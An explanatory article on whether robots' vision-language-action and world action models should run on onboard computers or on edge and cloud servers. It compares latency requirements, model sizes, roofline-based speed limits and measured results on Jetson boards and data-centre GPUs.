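# Onboard computing for robots and the case for running their AI models in the cloud

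## What do a robot's AI models compute, and where can they run?

Cloud robotics means running part of a robot's software on computers outside the robot, connected to it by a network. The idea has come back into discussion with physical AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Physical AI models have billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training that a computer must hold in memory to use the model. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and it takes a great deal of arithmetic for models of this size. A robot's own computer has to do that arithmetic on battery power, without overheating, and within the robot's limits on weight and price. Those limits are much looser for a server in a rack, but the robot can reach the server only through a network, which adds delay and sometimes fails.

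Where a model should run depends on what it computes and how soon the robot needs the result.

### From camera image to motor command

*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a robot that walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across a kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. The demonstration lasts four minutes and contains 61 separate actions, about one every four seconds.

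Three layers of software produce the movement. The slowest takes in the scene and the instruction and outputs a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter, as numbers for the next layer. This layer ran seven to nine times a second in the first version of the system, according to Figure's *Helix*. A faster layer combines the goal with readings from the head and palm cameras, the fingertip touch sensors and the joints, and outputs target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest layer, a small network of 10 million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Over four minutes, 61 actions therefore require 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands.

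Other builders divide the computation differently and use different names, but the range of speeds is about the same. The table shows the usual arrangement.

| Layer | What it computes | Usual rate | At the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The next step of the task | A few times a second, or as seldom as once in ten seconds | Take the cups from the top rack |
| Action generation | The path of arms and hands over the next moment | Several times a second | Reach for a cup and close the fingers |
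| Motor control | The command to each joint | Hundreds of times a second or more | Keep the cup level during a step |
| Protective reflexes | A stop or a withdrawal | A reaction within 1 to 10 milliseconds | Stop when the arm meets a person |

Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, a newsletter guide to inference for robots, gives ideal times of 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. The Next Web uses the same ranges and puts motor control and the emergency stop in the fastest one. Carr adds that learned reflexes barely exist yet, so a general-purpose robot will not dodge a baseball, for example. An emergency stop is much simpler, and industrial robots have had one for decades. Figure's layer that runs 200 times a second also fits these categories badly, because it is a learned action model that runs at the speed of motor control.

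Layers with such different rates can work together because the fast ones do not wait for the slow ones. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) explain in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis from the market-research company SemiAnalysis, that the action layer keeps acting on the most recent plan while the planning layer computes the next one. The robot can usually tolerate a plan that arrives half a second late, but it may fall if a motor command is that late.

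A robot that moves around a building needs further models. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, a measurement study from UC Berkeley and Microsoft, take as their standard task finding all the dirty dishes in an office and bringing them to the kitchen sink. They divide it into perception, planning, navigation and manipulation, and the urgency differs from one to the next:

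- To build a map that a person can search by words, one model separates the objects in each image, another relates them to language and another estimates depth. Updates to this map can take seconds or even minutes.
- A planning model that has to work out whether, say, the microwave is open can also take seconds.
- Navigation has far less time. In their test a small wheeled robot turns a corner and meets an obstacle that is missing from its map. A widely used mapping program can need many seconds to add the obstacle, too long to prevent a collision, so the researchers added a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and updates about ten times faster.
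- Manipulation, the actual grasping and placing, needs similarly quick responses.

### How an action model works

Most of the argument about where to run a robot's AI models concerns the models that generate actions. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Nvidia, gives the sizes of π0's parts for a robot with two arms and three cameras.

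The vision encoder, with 400 million parameters, converts each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens, the units of data that the rest of the model processes. Three cameras yield 768 tokens, and a short instruction adds about 32. These roughly 800 tokens go into the language backbone, a language model with 2 billion parameters, which relates the words to what the cameras show and keeps its intermediate results in memory. The action part, with 300 million parameters, reads those results and outputs the movement as 14 numbers for each moment, one for each joint in the two arms.

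π0 outputs 50 such moments in one run, or 700 numbers. A short sequence of future actions from a single run is an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) equates 50 actions with one second of motion, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. The robot does not have to carry out the whole chunk. If it executes 25 actions and then switches to a new chunk, the model has to run twice a second; if it executes all 50, once a second is enough. Longer stretches make for smoother motion and less computing, as Jiang and colleagues note, but they also slow the response to surprises. Should a cup slip, the arm continues with movements that the model computed before the slip until a newer chunk replaces them.

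The action part produces its 700 numbers by starting from random numbers and improving them in repeated passes, called denoising steps. The random start helps because often several different movements would be right. For example, an arm can reach around a glass on the left or on the right. A model that learns to give one best answer may average the two and send the hand into the glass. With random starting points, one run can settle on the left and another on the right.

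The mathematics is fairly simple in the version that π0 uses, called flow matching. During training the model receives a blend of a demonstrated action and random noise,

x = (1 − s) × noise + s × action,

where s runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action), and it learns to estimate the difference, action − noise. To generate a movement, the computer starts at s = 0 and repeatedly adds a fraction of the estimated difference. π0 takes ten steps, so it adds a tenth each time. Suppose the right target for one joint is 30 degrees and the random start happens to be −10. The difference is 40, and each step moves the value by 4 degrees. In practice the estimate shifts from step to step, and all 700 numbers change together. Fewer steps save time, at some risk to the quality of the movement.

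In π0, the vision encoder and the backbone run once for each chunk, and only the small action part repeats. Some other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, have no separate action part and generate movement one number at a time, as a chatbot generates text. A robot with 14 joints controlled that way would need 14 outputs in sequence for a single moment of motion.

A world action model, or WAM, needs more computation for each movement than a VLA because it predicts future video together with the actions that would produce it. The reason to use one, according to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, is that a VLA learns which action matches the present scene, whereas a WAM can also learn which action should lead to a useful next state. Nvidia's DreamZero denoises thousands of tokens of video, and according to Chiam and colleagues, each denoising step sends all of them through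 the whole 14-billion-parameter model. One run covers 1.6 seconds of motion.

### The robot, the edge server and the cloud

Any of these models can run onboard the robot, on an edge server, or in the cloud. Onboard compute is the robot's own processors and memory, and in current research it is often one of Nvidia's Jetson boards. An edge server is a computer near the robots, usually in the same building, that they reach over a local network. The cloud is computers in data centres that the robots reach over a wide-area network such as the internet.

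The test set-up of Pohland and colleagues includes onboard, edge and cloud computers. Their robots carried two generations of Jetson, the Orin with 32 gigabytes of memory and the Thor with 128. The robots connected to a nearby server and workstation over Wi-Fi or a private 5G network, and a secured link connected that edge equipment to a rented machine with a larger GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The robot sends images to the server and receives actions back. Engineers can also split one model between the robot and a server, so that the robot sends partly processed data instead of images.

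"Offloading" can mean using either an edge server or the cloud, which causes much confusion because their delays differ greatly. Chiam and colleagues assume a 10-millisecond round trip to a server on the same premises. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* puts the average round trip to the cloud at about 100 milliseconds, and The Next Web gives a range of roughly 30 to 300 milliseconds for wide-area connections. A robot that executes 50 actions a second completes half an action in 10 milliseconds, five actions in 100 and fifteen in 300. The model's computing time adds to these delays.

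Loose wording adds to the confusion. Chiam and colleagues argue for "datacenter" GPUs, but in their main cost calculation the word describes the type of chip, and the GPU is on site, near the robots. Such a result supports using an edge server, but it is much weaker evidence for using a data centre several hundred kilometres away.

### An old idea and a new dispute

The idea of moving a robot's computing to the cloud predates the AI models that robots now use. In 2010 the roboticist James Kuffner presented "Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots" at a workshop at a humanoid robotics conference, and the DAvinCi project proposed cloud software for service robots. RoboEarth, an EU-funded project that ran from December 2009 to November 2013, built a shared store from which robots could fetch object models, maps and task descriptions. In 2013 Ben Kehoe, Kuffner and others connected a PR2, a two-armed research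 robot, to Google's object-recognition service and had it grasp the objects the service recognised. Kehoe and colleagues surveyed the field in 2015 and described four benefits: access to shared data, remote computation, learning across many robots, and remote help from people.

Many of these early systems used the network for recognition, maps and stored knowledge, and could keep urgent work local. C2TAM, a mapping system from this period, kept visual tracking local and sent only the heavier job of refining the map to the cloud. *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics* (2019) argued that a robot should offload "only when necessary or highly beneficial", since earlier work had paid too little attention to network congestion and delay. Models with billions of parameters have reopened the question of what to offload, because the program that generates the motion may now itself be too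 large for the robot. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compares OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters, with an action predictor that runs in real time on a robot and has 7.4 million, almost a thousand times fewer.

The survey calls the choice between onboard and hosted inference an open debate. People who favour offloading point to the limits of onboard hardware. Physical Intelligence does not want to be "forever limited to the size of a model we can fit" on a mobile robot. Chiam and colleagues argue that affordable onboard hardware limits what a robot can do, and that general-purpose work will need large planning models. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that moving inference off the robot can improve task success and efficiency. Microsoft sells cloud computing and SemiAnalysis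 sells research on the data-centre chip market, so neither is neutral. The argument also depends on robot models continuing to improve as they grow, as language models have, which Chiam and colleagues treat as an open question because robot data is so scarce.

Running models on the robot avoids depending on a network. Google DeepMind (2025) built a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot, citing applications that cannot tolerate delay and places with an intermittent connection or none. A robot that needs a server to move its arms stops being useful, and may become dangerous, when the connection drops. Limited onboard hardware is also less of an obstacle than it was. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of VLAs on onboard computers, describes running them on the robot as increasingly feasible. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (December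 2026) says that two models about 60% smaller than π0.5, the successor to π0, ran on an onboard computer where π0.5 ran out of memory. Their maker, Multiverse Computing, develops technology for shrinking models, and its comparison of task scores comes from simulation.

Chiam and colleagues would keep fast motor control and safety on the robot, with a simple fallback for a lost connection. Hardly anyone objects to running a planner in the cloud if the robot can safely wait for it. Action generation is harder to place because it needs both a large model and a quick answer. A VLA such as π0 handles both scene understanding and movement, so if it runs on a server, the server also computes the arm's next second of motion, unless engineers split the model between the robot and the server.

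## How large are robot models becoming, and why does size slow them down?

The case for generating actions off the robot becomes stronger if action models grow, but so far their sizes have fallen as well as risen. RT-2, presented by Google DeepMind in 2023, had up to 55 billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues list it among the models that robots reached through the cloud. Later VLAs were much smaller. SmolVLA, released by the AI company Hugging Face in 2025, has 450 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest version of RT-2.

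| Model | Builder | Year | Kind | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | Google DeepMind | 2023 | VLA | 55 billion |
| OpenVLA | Stanford University and others | 2024 | VLA | 7 billion |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | 2024 | VLA | 2.7 billion |
| GR00T N1 | Nvidia | 2025 | VLA | 2.2 billion |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | 2025 | VLA | 0.45 billion |
| GR00T N1.6 | Nvidia | 2025 | VLA | 3 billion |
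| π0.7 | Physical Intelligence | 2026 | VLA | 5 billion |
| DreamZero | Nvidia | 2026 | WAM | 14 billion |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | Academic project | 2026 | WAM | 5 billion, plus an action part |
| ScaleVLA | Galbot and Chinese universities | 2026 | VLA | 552 billion, plus an action part |

The counts are not fully comparable. Jiang and colleagues count 2.7 billion parameters in π0, leaving out its vocabulary table. Nvidia's model page for *GR00T-N1-2B* lists 2.19 billion, while *PointWAM* (2026), which uses GR00T N1.6 as a baseline, gives 3 billion for that version. Chiam and colleagues give the figures for π0.7 and DreamZero and place most leading robot models of 2026 between those two sizes. The largest language models, by comparison, have trillions of parameters.

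Chiam and colleagues attribute the gap to the order in which robot builders work. A language-model company trains a model first and then finds hardware to run it, whereas a robot builder usually has to start with a computer that the robot can carry and the customer can afford, and then design a model to fit. If they are right, the limits of onboard computers shaped the small models of 2024 and 2025 at least as much as the needs of the task did. Robot models are also small because robot data is scarce, which a bigger computer would not change.

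WAMs made robot models larger again because their builders start from video-generation models, which are already large. Two reports from late 2026 describe models much larger than DreamZero. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) covers a model that would be close to RT-2 in size, though a parameter count doesn't show that a model works well. The other report describes ScaleVLA, a research model that uses a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to interpret the scene.

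Meanwhile, some of the same companies still build models that run on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind (2026) released a new family of robot models in July 2026 that includes Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA optimised to run locally. The range of model sizes has therefore widened much more than the typical size has grown.

### Do larger models perform better?

Jiang and colleagues assume that larger VLAs are more accurate, citing the robotics company Generalist AI. Xiaomi (2026) reports a similar pattern for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which it trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation. The model's validation action error, which measures how far its predicted movements differ from demonstrations kept out of training, fell steadily as the data and the model grew. This error is easy to compute, but a robot can match the demonstrations closely on average and still miss a socket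 by a millimetre.

The most direct test of size so far is *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze vision-language models of 2, 8, 32 and 552 billion parameters and attached the same kind of action part to each. Within each test, they trained every version on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps. The table gives success rates in percent on four simulated tests. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Cosmos-Reason2 and the second is for Qwen3-VL at the same size.

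| Test | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: familiar tabletop tasks | 90.7 / 91.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 / 93.6 | 96.1 |
| LIBERO-PRO: the same, with altered objects and scenes | 23.3 / 29.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 / 22.8 | 45.1 |
| RoboCasa: unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations per task | 42.8 / 45.2 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 54.9 |
| DexJoCo: two-handed tasks, fully randomised | 20.7 / 22.1 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 24.4 |

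The largest model has the best result in every row. But between 2 and 32 billion parameters, the results show little sign of a trend outside the familiar tasks, and the 32-billion Qwen model did worse than the 2-billion one on LIBERO-PRO. A robot builder choosing within that range would have had little reason to choose the larger model.

The jump at 552 billion parameters is hard to interpret because DeepSeek's model belongs to a different family from the others and has a different internal design. It also received 568 tokens for each observation in the kitchen test, while the smaller models received 212. Most of its lead may come from its size or from better pretraining, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

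Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, and the large model's advantage shrank as the data grew. On one group of LIBERO tasks, with five demonstrations per task, the 2-billion-parameter model succeeded 39.4% of the time and the 552-billion-parameter model 77.4%. With 50 demonstrations, the 32-billion model nearly matched the largest, at 95.2% against 95.4%. On a group of longer tasks, also with 50 demonstrations, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the largest. A company that can collect plenty of demonstrations for one fixed job may gain nothing from a very large model, but a household robot will keep encountering objects that nobody demonstrated.

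In a test on a real two-armed robot, the models had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. From the usual starting position, ScaleVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the 2-billion-parameter version in 4 of 10, even though their validation action errors were similar. That is a reason to be careful with Xiaomi's result. A third version succeeded in 8 of 10 using the vision and language part of π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on large amounts of robot data. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is not meaningful. Training on robot data had closed most of the gap between the 2-billion-parameter version and ScaleVLA, at a small fraction of ScaleVLA's size.

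More data can also improve a model without making it larger. Nvidia announced GR00T 2, a WAM, on 9 November 2026 (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL*, 2026). Nvidia found that the model's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the company added human video to the training, according to 易's article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026).

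General-purpose AI models offer a different kind of evidence that size helps. The same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through agent software, completed 74.8% of the tasks in a simulated robot benchmark and beat several models built for robots. It took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, too slow to catch a slipping cup. Yu and colleagues attribute the delay to repeated reasoning and checking before each move. Broad pretraining evidently helps with robot tasks, but nobody has yet shown how much of the benefit requires running a huge model while the robot acts, and how much a smaller model could acquire in training.

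### Where the minimum time comes from

To run a model, a processor has to fetch the parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Both take time, and a good program does them simultaneously, fetching the next parameters while it calculates with the present ones. The slower of the two then sets the pace. For each operation, such as one layer's multiplication,

minimum time = max(FLOPs ÷ compute speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth).

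FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from its memory. Engineers use the roofline model, which takes both into account, to estimate the minimum time for each of the model's operations, such as a matrix multiplication. The minimum latency of the whole model is the sum of these times, plus any time the data spends on a network.

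π0's action part makes a good example. It has 0.3 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 0.6 gigabytes (GB), and with ten denoising steps the processor reads all of it ten times, 6 GB in total. Jetson Thor reads 270 GB per second and therefore needs about 22 milliseconds. A B100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, reads 8,000 GB per second and needs 0.75 milliseconds.

The arithmetic takes less time than reading the memory. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for each of the 50 moments in the chunk, or 30 billion operations per step and 300 billion for all ten steps. Thor can do 400 trillion operations a second at its peak, so it needs 0.75 milliseconds for the calculations and spends the rest of the 22 milliseconds waiting for memory. A chip with twice the compute speed and the same memory would not generate this movement any faster. Storing each parameter in one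 byte instead of two would roughly halve the time.

Jiang and colleagues calculate 26.2 milliseconds for Thor and 0.91 milliseconds for the B100, including smaller items such as reading the backbone's stored results. The simple estimate accounts for more than four fifths of each total.

The language backbone gives a different result because it processes about 800 tokens at once. The B100 reads the backbone's 2 billion parameters, which occupy 4 GB, in half a millisecond but takes 1.8 milliseconds to perform the 3.2 trillion operations, so arithmetic limits its speed. Thor would take 8 milliseconds for the operations but takes 15 to read the parameters, so memory bandwidth is again the limit.

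Dividing a chip's compute speed by its memory bandwidth gives a rough threshold, in operations per byte, below which memory bandwidth limits a model's speed. The threshold is about 1,480 for Thor and about 220 for the B100. With 2-byte parameters, a model performs roughly one operation per byte for every token it processes together, so a part that handles 50 tokens falls below both thresholds and a part that handles 800 falls between them. A more exact count by Jiang and colleagues gives 321 operations per byte for π0's vision encoder, 543 for its backbone and 54 for its action part. Memory bandwidth therefore limits all three parts on Thor, but only the action part on the B100.

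Chiam and colleagues stress compute speed instead, and describe the vision and language stages of VLAs as compute-bound on any capable GPU. The calculation supports this for data-centre GPUs but not for Thor, the computer that matters most for the onboard case. Thor's low-power memory holds 128 GB, enough for about 60 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, but reading them once would take nearly half a second, which is much too slow for controlling a robot.

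### VLA-Perf and what it predicts for larger models

Jiang and colleagues apply this formula to whole systems with a program called VLA-Perf. A user enters the model's dimensions, the chip's speed and the network's properties, and the program adds up the minimum times. Because this requires no robot or GPU, the researchers could compare hundreds of combinations, including some with models that nobody has built.

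VLA-Perf's predictions are optimistic because it assumes that every operation reaches the chip's peak speed and that the software adds no delay. The researchers checked it against one real system, a version of π0 that other engineers had tuned for the RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers. With one camera, VLA-Perf predicted 14.7 milliseconds and the real system took 20.0; with three cameras, the figures were 30.4 and 36.8. The tuned program thus reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. That is good agreement for an idealised calculation, but the check covered only one model on one card and did not include Thor or the B100. Ordinary software also uses a chip less efficiently than a program tuned by specialists.

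For π0 with three cameras and no network, VLA-Perf gives these limits:

| Computer | Compute speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Time for one run | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 400 | 270 | 52.6 ms | 19.0 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1,008 | 31.1 ms | 32.2 |
| A100 | 312 | 2,039 | 16.2 ms | 61.7 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 6.2 ms | 162.5 |
| B100 | 1,750 | 8,000 | 3.2 ms | 314.4 |

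The bottom three rows are data-centre GPUs. Jiang and colleagues consider 10 runs per second acceptable and 100 high performance, based on cameras that record 24 to 60 frames per second. Thor runs π0 fast enough to be acceptable. It has more than twice the compute speed of the RTX 4090 and runs the model more slowly only because of its memory. A robot that switches chunks every 25 actions needs only two runs per second, which is well within Thor's capacity.

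That room disappears as the model grows. Jiang and colleagues estimated how fast larger, hypothetical versions of π0 would run. They enlarged each part of the model, replacing its language backbone with Llama 2 models and scaling up the action part to match. Runs per second fall as follows, with a dash where the model exceeds the computer's memory.

| Size of the whole model | Size of the action part | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
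|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.3 billion | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.1 | – | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | 11.7 billion | – | – | 9.6 |

Under ideal conditions, Thor can barely run a 16.7-billion-parameter model twice per second, which leaves no margin for slower software or other programs on the same computer, while the B100 can run an 81-billion-parameter model nearly ten times per second. These larger versions exist only as specifications, so the table is evidence only about speed. We don't know whether an 81-billion-parameter π0 would handle dishes any better.

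Part of the slowdown comes from how the researchers scaled the model. The whole model grows about sixfold between the first row and the third, but the action part, which runs ten times per chunk, grows almost tenfold. In the third row, reading the action part's 2.9 billion parameters ten times takes Thor about 215 milliseconds, close to half of the total. A builder who wanted a larger backbone could leave the action part small.

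Yu and colleagues did this, and the times they measured on data-centre GPUs increase much less with model size. On an H200, a newer relative of the H100, one run took 115 milliseconds with a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos backbone and 141 milliseconds with a 32-billion-parameter one. The action part accounted for about 70 milliseconds in both cases.

Software overhead probably hides much of the effect of size in these figures. An H200 can read 4 GB of parameters in about a millisecond, yet the 2-billion-parameter backbone took 45 milliseconds, so most of that time must have gone to something other than reading parameters. Better software would speed up such a system more than a smaller model would. It would help less with a 32-billion-parameter model on Thor, where reading the 64 GB of parameters once takes almost a quarter of a second regardless of the software.

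ScaleVLA has 276 times the parameters of the smallest version but took only 1.9 times as long, 216 milliseconds, because parameters that the processor does not read add no time. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so it has many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. ScaleVLA also runs only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers and passes their output to the action part.

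It may still take up memory, and ScaleVLA needed four H200s while the others needed one. At one byte each, 552 billion parameters occupy 552 GB, more than four times Thor's memory, although a builder could leave out the unused layers. These designs weaken the link between size and delay, but they suit a server with a lot of memory much better than a robot.

ScaleVLA had the longest delay per chunk of the three versions, at 384 milliseconds including the trip to the server and back, compared with 262 for the version based on π0.5. It still finished the charger task sooner, with a median time of 114 seconds for a successful attempt compared with 132, because it aligned the plug with less fumbling. The charger lay still on a table while the model computed, but the extra tenth of a second would matter more with a moving object or a person reaching into the workspace.

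### Longer memory and predicted video

A model can also become slower without gaining any parameters. π0 computes its movements from the current camera images alone, so it has no record of which cupboard it has already opened. To give it a memory, engineers can store the backbone's intermediate results for earlier images and use them all when processing each new image. Jiang and colleagues calculated that every past observation from three cameras would add about 13 megabytes. The processor has to read the whole store on each run.

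With 100 observations in memory, Thor slows from 19 runs per second to 8.1. With 1,000, it slows to 1.3, while the B100 still reaches 11.7. At 10,000, the stored observations alone take up 132 GB, too much for Thor, and the B100 slows to 1.2 runs per second.

If a robot stores ten observations a second, 100 observations cover the last 10 seconds and 1,000 cover less than two minutes. At that rate, the four-minute dishwasher demonstration would produce 2,400 observations and about 32 GB of stored results. Thor has enough memory for that, but if the same trend holds, each run would take it nearly two seconds. A robot does not need to keep every frame, so a builder could store one observation a second or compress the older ones. Still, demand for longer memory is growing. *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia announcement (Docca, 2026), describes RoboTTT, a robot model and training method that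 extends visual context by three orders of magnitude over earlier leading models.

A large model slows down further when it has to make repeated passes through its parameters. In VLA-Perf, raising π0's denoising steps from 10 to 50 on a B100 makes the action part five times slower and the whole model 2.15 times slower. Lengthening the chunk from 50 moments to 250 adds only 11% to the total time, since the processor reads the same parameters either way. Generating the movement one number at a time is far slower. A version of π0 that did so would read its 2-billion-parameter backbone 700 times per chunk and take 328 milliseconds on a B100 instead of 3.2.

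WAMs such as DreamZero combine a large model, many tokens and repeated passes. If we take 4,000 tokens as a round figure for DreamZero's video, one denoising step through its 14 billion parameters requires 112 trillion operations, more than 3,000 times as many as a step in π0. At peak speed, Thor would need 0.28 seconds for that step and the B100 would need 0.06 seconds. Thor takes only 0.1 seconds to read the parameters, so compute speed limits the step even on the robot, and faster memory would not help.

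Chiam and colleagues report that DreamZero needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre GPUs to reach about seven runs per second, and estimate that a single Thor would complete less than one per second. Each run covers 1.6 seconds of motion, so if the computer takes longer than that to finish the next run, the robot has to stop and wait.

Some WAMs avoid most of this work. HumanWAM-Vanilla, the model in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), learns to predict video and actions together, but its action part does not use any future frames. When the robot is working, the model can therefore skip the video and denoise only the actions. It keeps what it learned from video in training but cannot examine a predicted future before the robot moves. Nvidia has also made a lighter version of GR00T 2, called Turbo, which according to 易 runs on a humanoid's own Jetson Thor at about 124 milliseconds per prediction. If the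 lighter version performs well enough, a builder can use a WAM without moving it off the robot.

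## How well do current models run on a robot's own computer?

Calculated limits show how fast a model could run at best. The most complete measurements of real speed come from *Offload or Overload*, the March 2026 study by Pohland and colleagues. The researchers argue for offloading, and six of the seven work at Microsoft, which sells cloud computing. But some of their results support running the models onboard.

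The researchers used three robots. Stretch 3 is a $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper, intended for homes and workplaces. TurtleBot 4 costs $2,000 and has wheels and a camera but no arm. The third is a pair of SO-101 arms, about $300 each, which stand on a table with a camera above them. The onboard computers were three Nvidia boards: the Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, the AGX Orin with 32 GB and Thor with 128 GB.

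For comparison, the researchers ran the same software on an A100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, over a connection with a round trip of less than 15 milliseconds. They repeated each task twenty times. The connection was close to ideal, so the A100 results show the benefit of a faster chip without most of the delay a network can add. But the A100 dates from 2020, and a current data-centre GPU would be several times faster.

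### Fitting the models in memory

The CPU and GPU on a Jetson board share one memory, so the AI models have to fit alongside the operating system and other programs. The obstacle-avoidance program needs only about 2 GB, but the full set of models for mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation needs about 50 GB with the operating system, even without DreamZero. A robot with a Nano or a 32 GB Orin cannot keep them all loaded. It could load each model when needed, but that takes many seconds, which is too long in the middle of a grasp.

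Thor holds the full set with more than half its memory free. Nvidia also sells a 64 GB version of the AGX Orin, which in theory has room for 50 GB. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested that version.

The models account for less than half of the 50 GB. π0.5, the planner's language model and the three main mapping models took up about 23 GB of GPU memory in total on the A100. Much of the rest must be the operating system, image data and supporting software, whose memory use engineers could probably reduce.

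DreamZero alone needed more than 120 GB of CPU and GPU memory combined, though its 14 billion parameters take up only 28 GB at 2 bytes each. The model also ran on an A100 with 80 GB, so a good part of the total must have been outside the GPU. The paper is inconsistent about whether Thor can run DreamZero. It gives a running time for Thor but later says that only server-class GPUs can host the model.

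### Mapping, planning and navigation

Pohland and colleagues timed how long each computer took to build a searchable map from 30 seconds of video (450 images). Thor took 1.59 times as long as the A100, and the Orin took 4.83 times as long. The model that separates the objects in each image took up most of the time.

None of the three could keep up with the camera. That one model takes the A100 about 0.37 seconds per image, so 450 images take nearly three minutes. If someone moves a chair, the map will be out of date for a while wherever the software runs. Thor takes longer, but a robot that can work with a three-minute-old map can probably work with a five-minute-old one.

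In the planning test, Stretch 3 had to find out whether the laboratory door was open. This took an average of 312 seconds with the A100, 360 with Thor and 511 with the Orin. Most of the extra time on the slower boards came from running the vision-language model that names the objects in the images. Part of each total is driving time, which a faster GPU does not shorten.

In the navigation test, the TurtleBot avoided the unmapped obstacle around the corner in all 20 runs with the A100, Thor and Orin, but in only 14 with the Nano. The Nano updated the map about as quickly as the others on average, but its update times varied more, and some reached half a second. A slower robot would have had more time to react, but slowing robots down would make a warehouse less productive. For a builder who can afford the Orin, a server offered no benefit in this test.

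### The handover test

The most important test for the dispute over action models used π0.5 on the two SO-101 arms. After extra training on the task, the model had to pick up a roll of tape with one arm, pass it to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds.

| Computer | Time to compute an action chunk | Successful attempts | Average length of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 60 ms | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 s |
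| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | 6 of 20 (30%) | 42 s |

With the Orin, the arms ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, so they kept stopping and starting. Each new chunk was also based on images already 440 milliseconds old. The arms failed when picking up the tape or handing it over, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to drop it. The researchers expected the task to need a delay as short as 100 to 200 milliseconds, which Thor achieves but the Orin does not.

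The number of runs per second is a poor guide to whether a board is fast enough. The Orin takes 440 milliseconds per run, so it can compute two chunks per second. That is enough for a robot that switches chunks every 25 actions, but the Orin still failed 14 times out of 20.

The arms succeeded no more often and finished no sooner with the A100, a data-centre GPU, than with Thor, even though the A100 computed each chunk more than twice as fast. This is evidence against offloading action models as a general rule. Pohland and colleagues conclude that robots need either an expensive onboard upgrade or offloading, and on this task the upgrade was enough. The remaining objections to Thor are its price and its power use, which shortens battery life by hours.

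Twenty attempts are enough to show that the Orin did worse than Thor at this task. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 16 against 6 would arise by chance about four times in a thousand, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The chance is about two in a hundred for the Nano's 14 against 20 in the navigation test.

The tie between Thor and the A100 is much less precise. Each succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, so their true success rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction, and a company with a hundred robots would care about far smaller differences. Twenty attempts are also too few to establish a ten-point difference, such as the drop the researchers report after adding network delay, because ten points is only two attempts.

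Thor also ran only one job at a time in these tests. A working robot may need to update its map while its arms move, and even the A100 took 75% longer to run π0.5 when it split its time between π0.5 and the mapping program under the default settings. A Thor running the full set of models may therefore take longer than 144 milliseconds to produce a chunk.

### DreamZero is too slow on both

DreamZero took 19.27 seconds per run on Thor and 6.22 seconds on the A100. Each run covers 1.6 seconds of motion, so Thor is about twelve times too slow for continuous movement and the A100 almost four times too slow. The researchers fed the model recorded video of a robot reaching for a frying pan, so the test measured speed but not whether the model could complete the task.

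This model is the study's clearest example of one that current onboard hardware cannot run usefully. Moving it to an A100 server like the one in the study would not make it fast enough either. It ran fast enough on two GB200s, which are far more powerful and expensive than an A100.

### How much of the delay is due to software?

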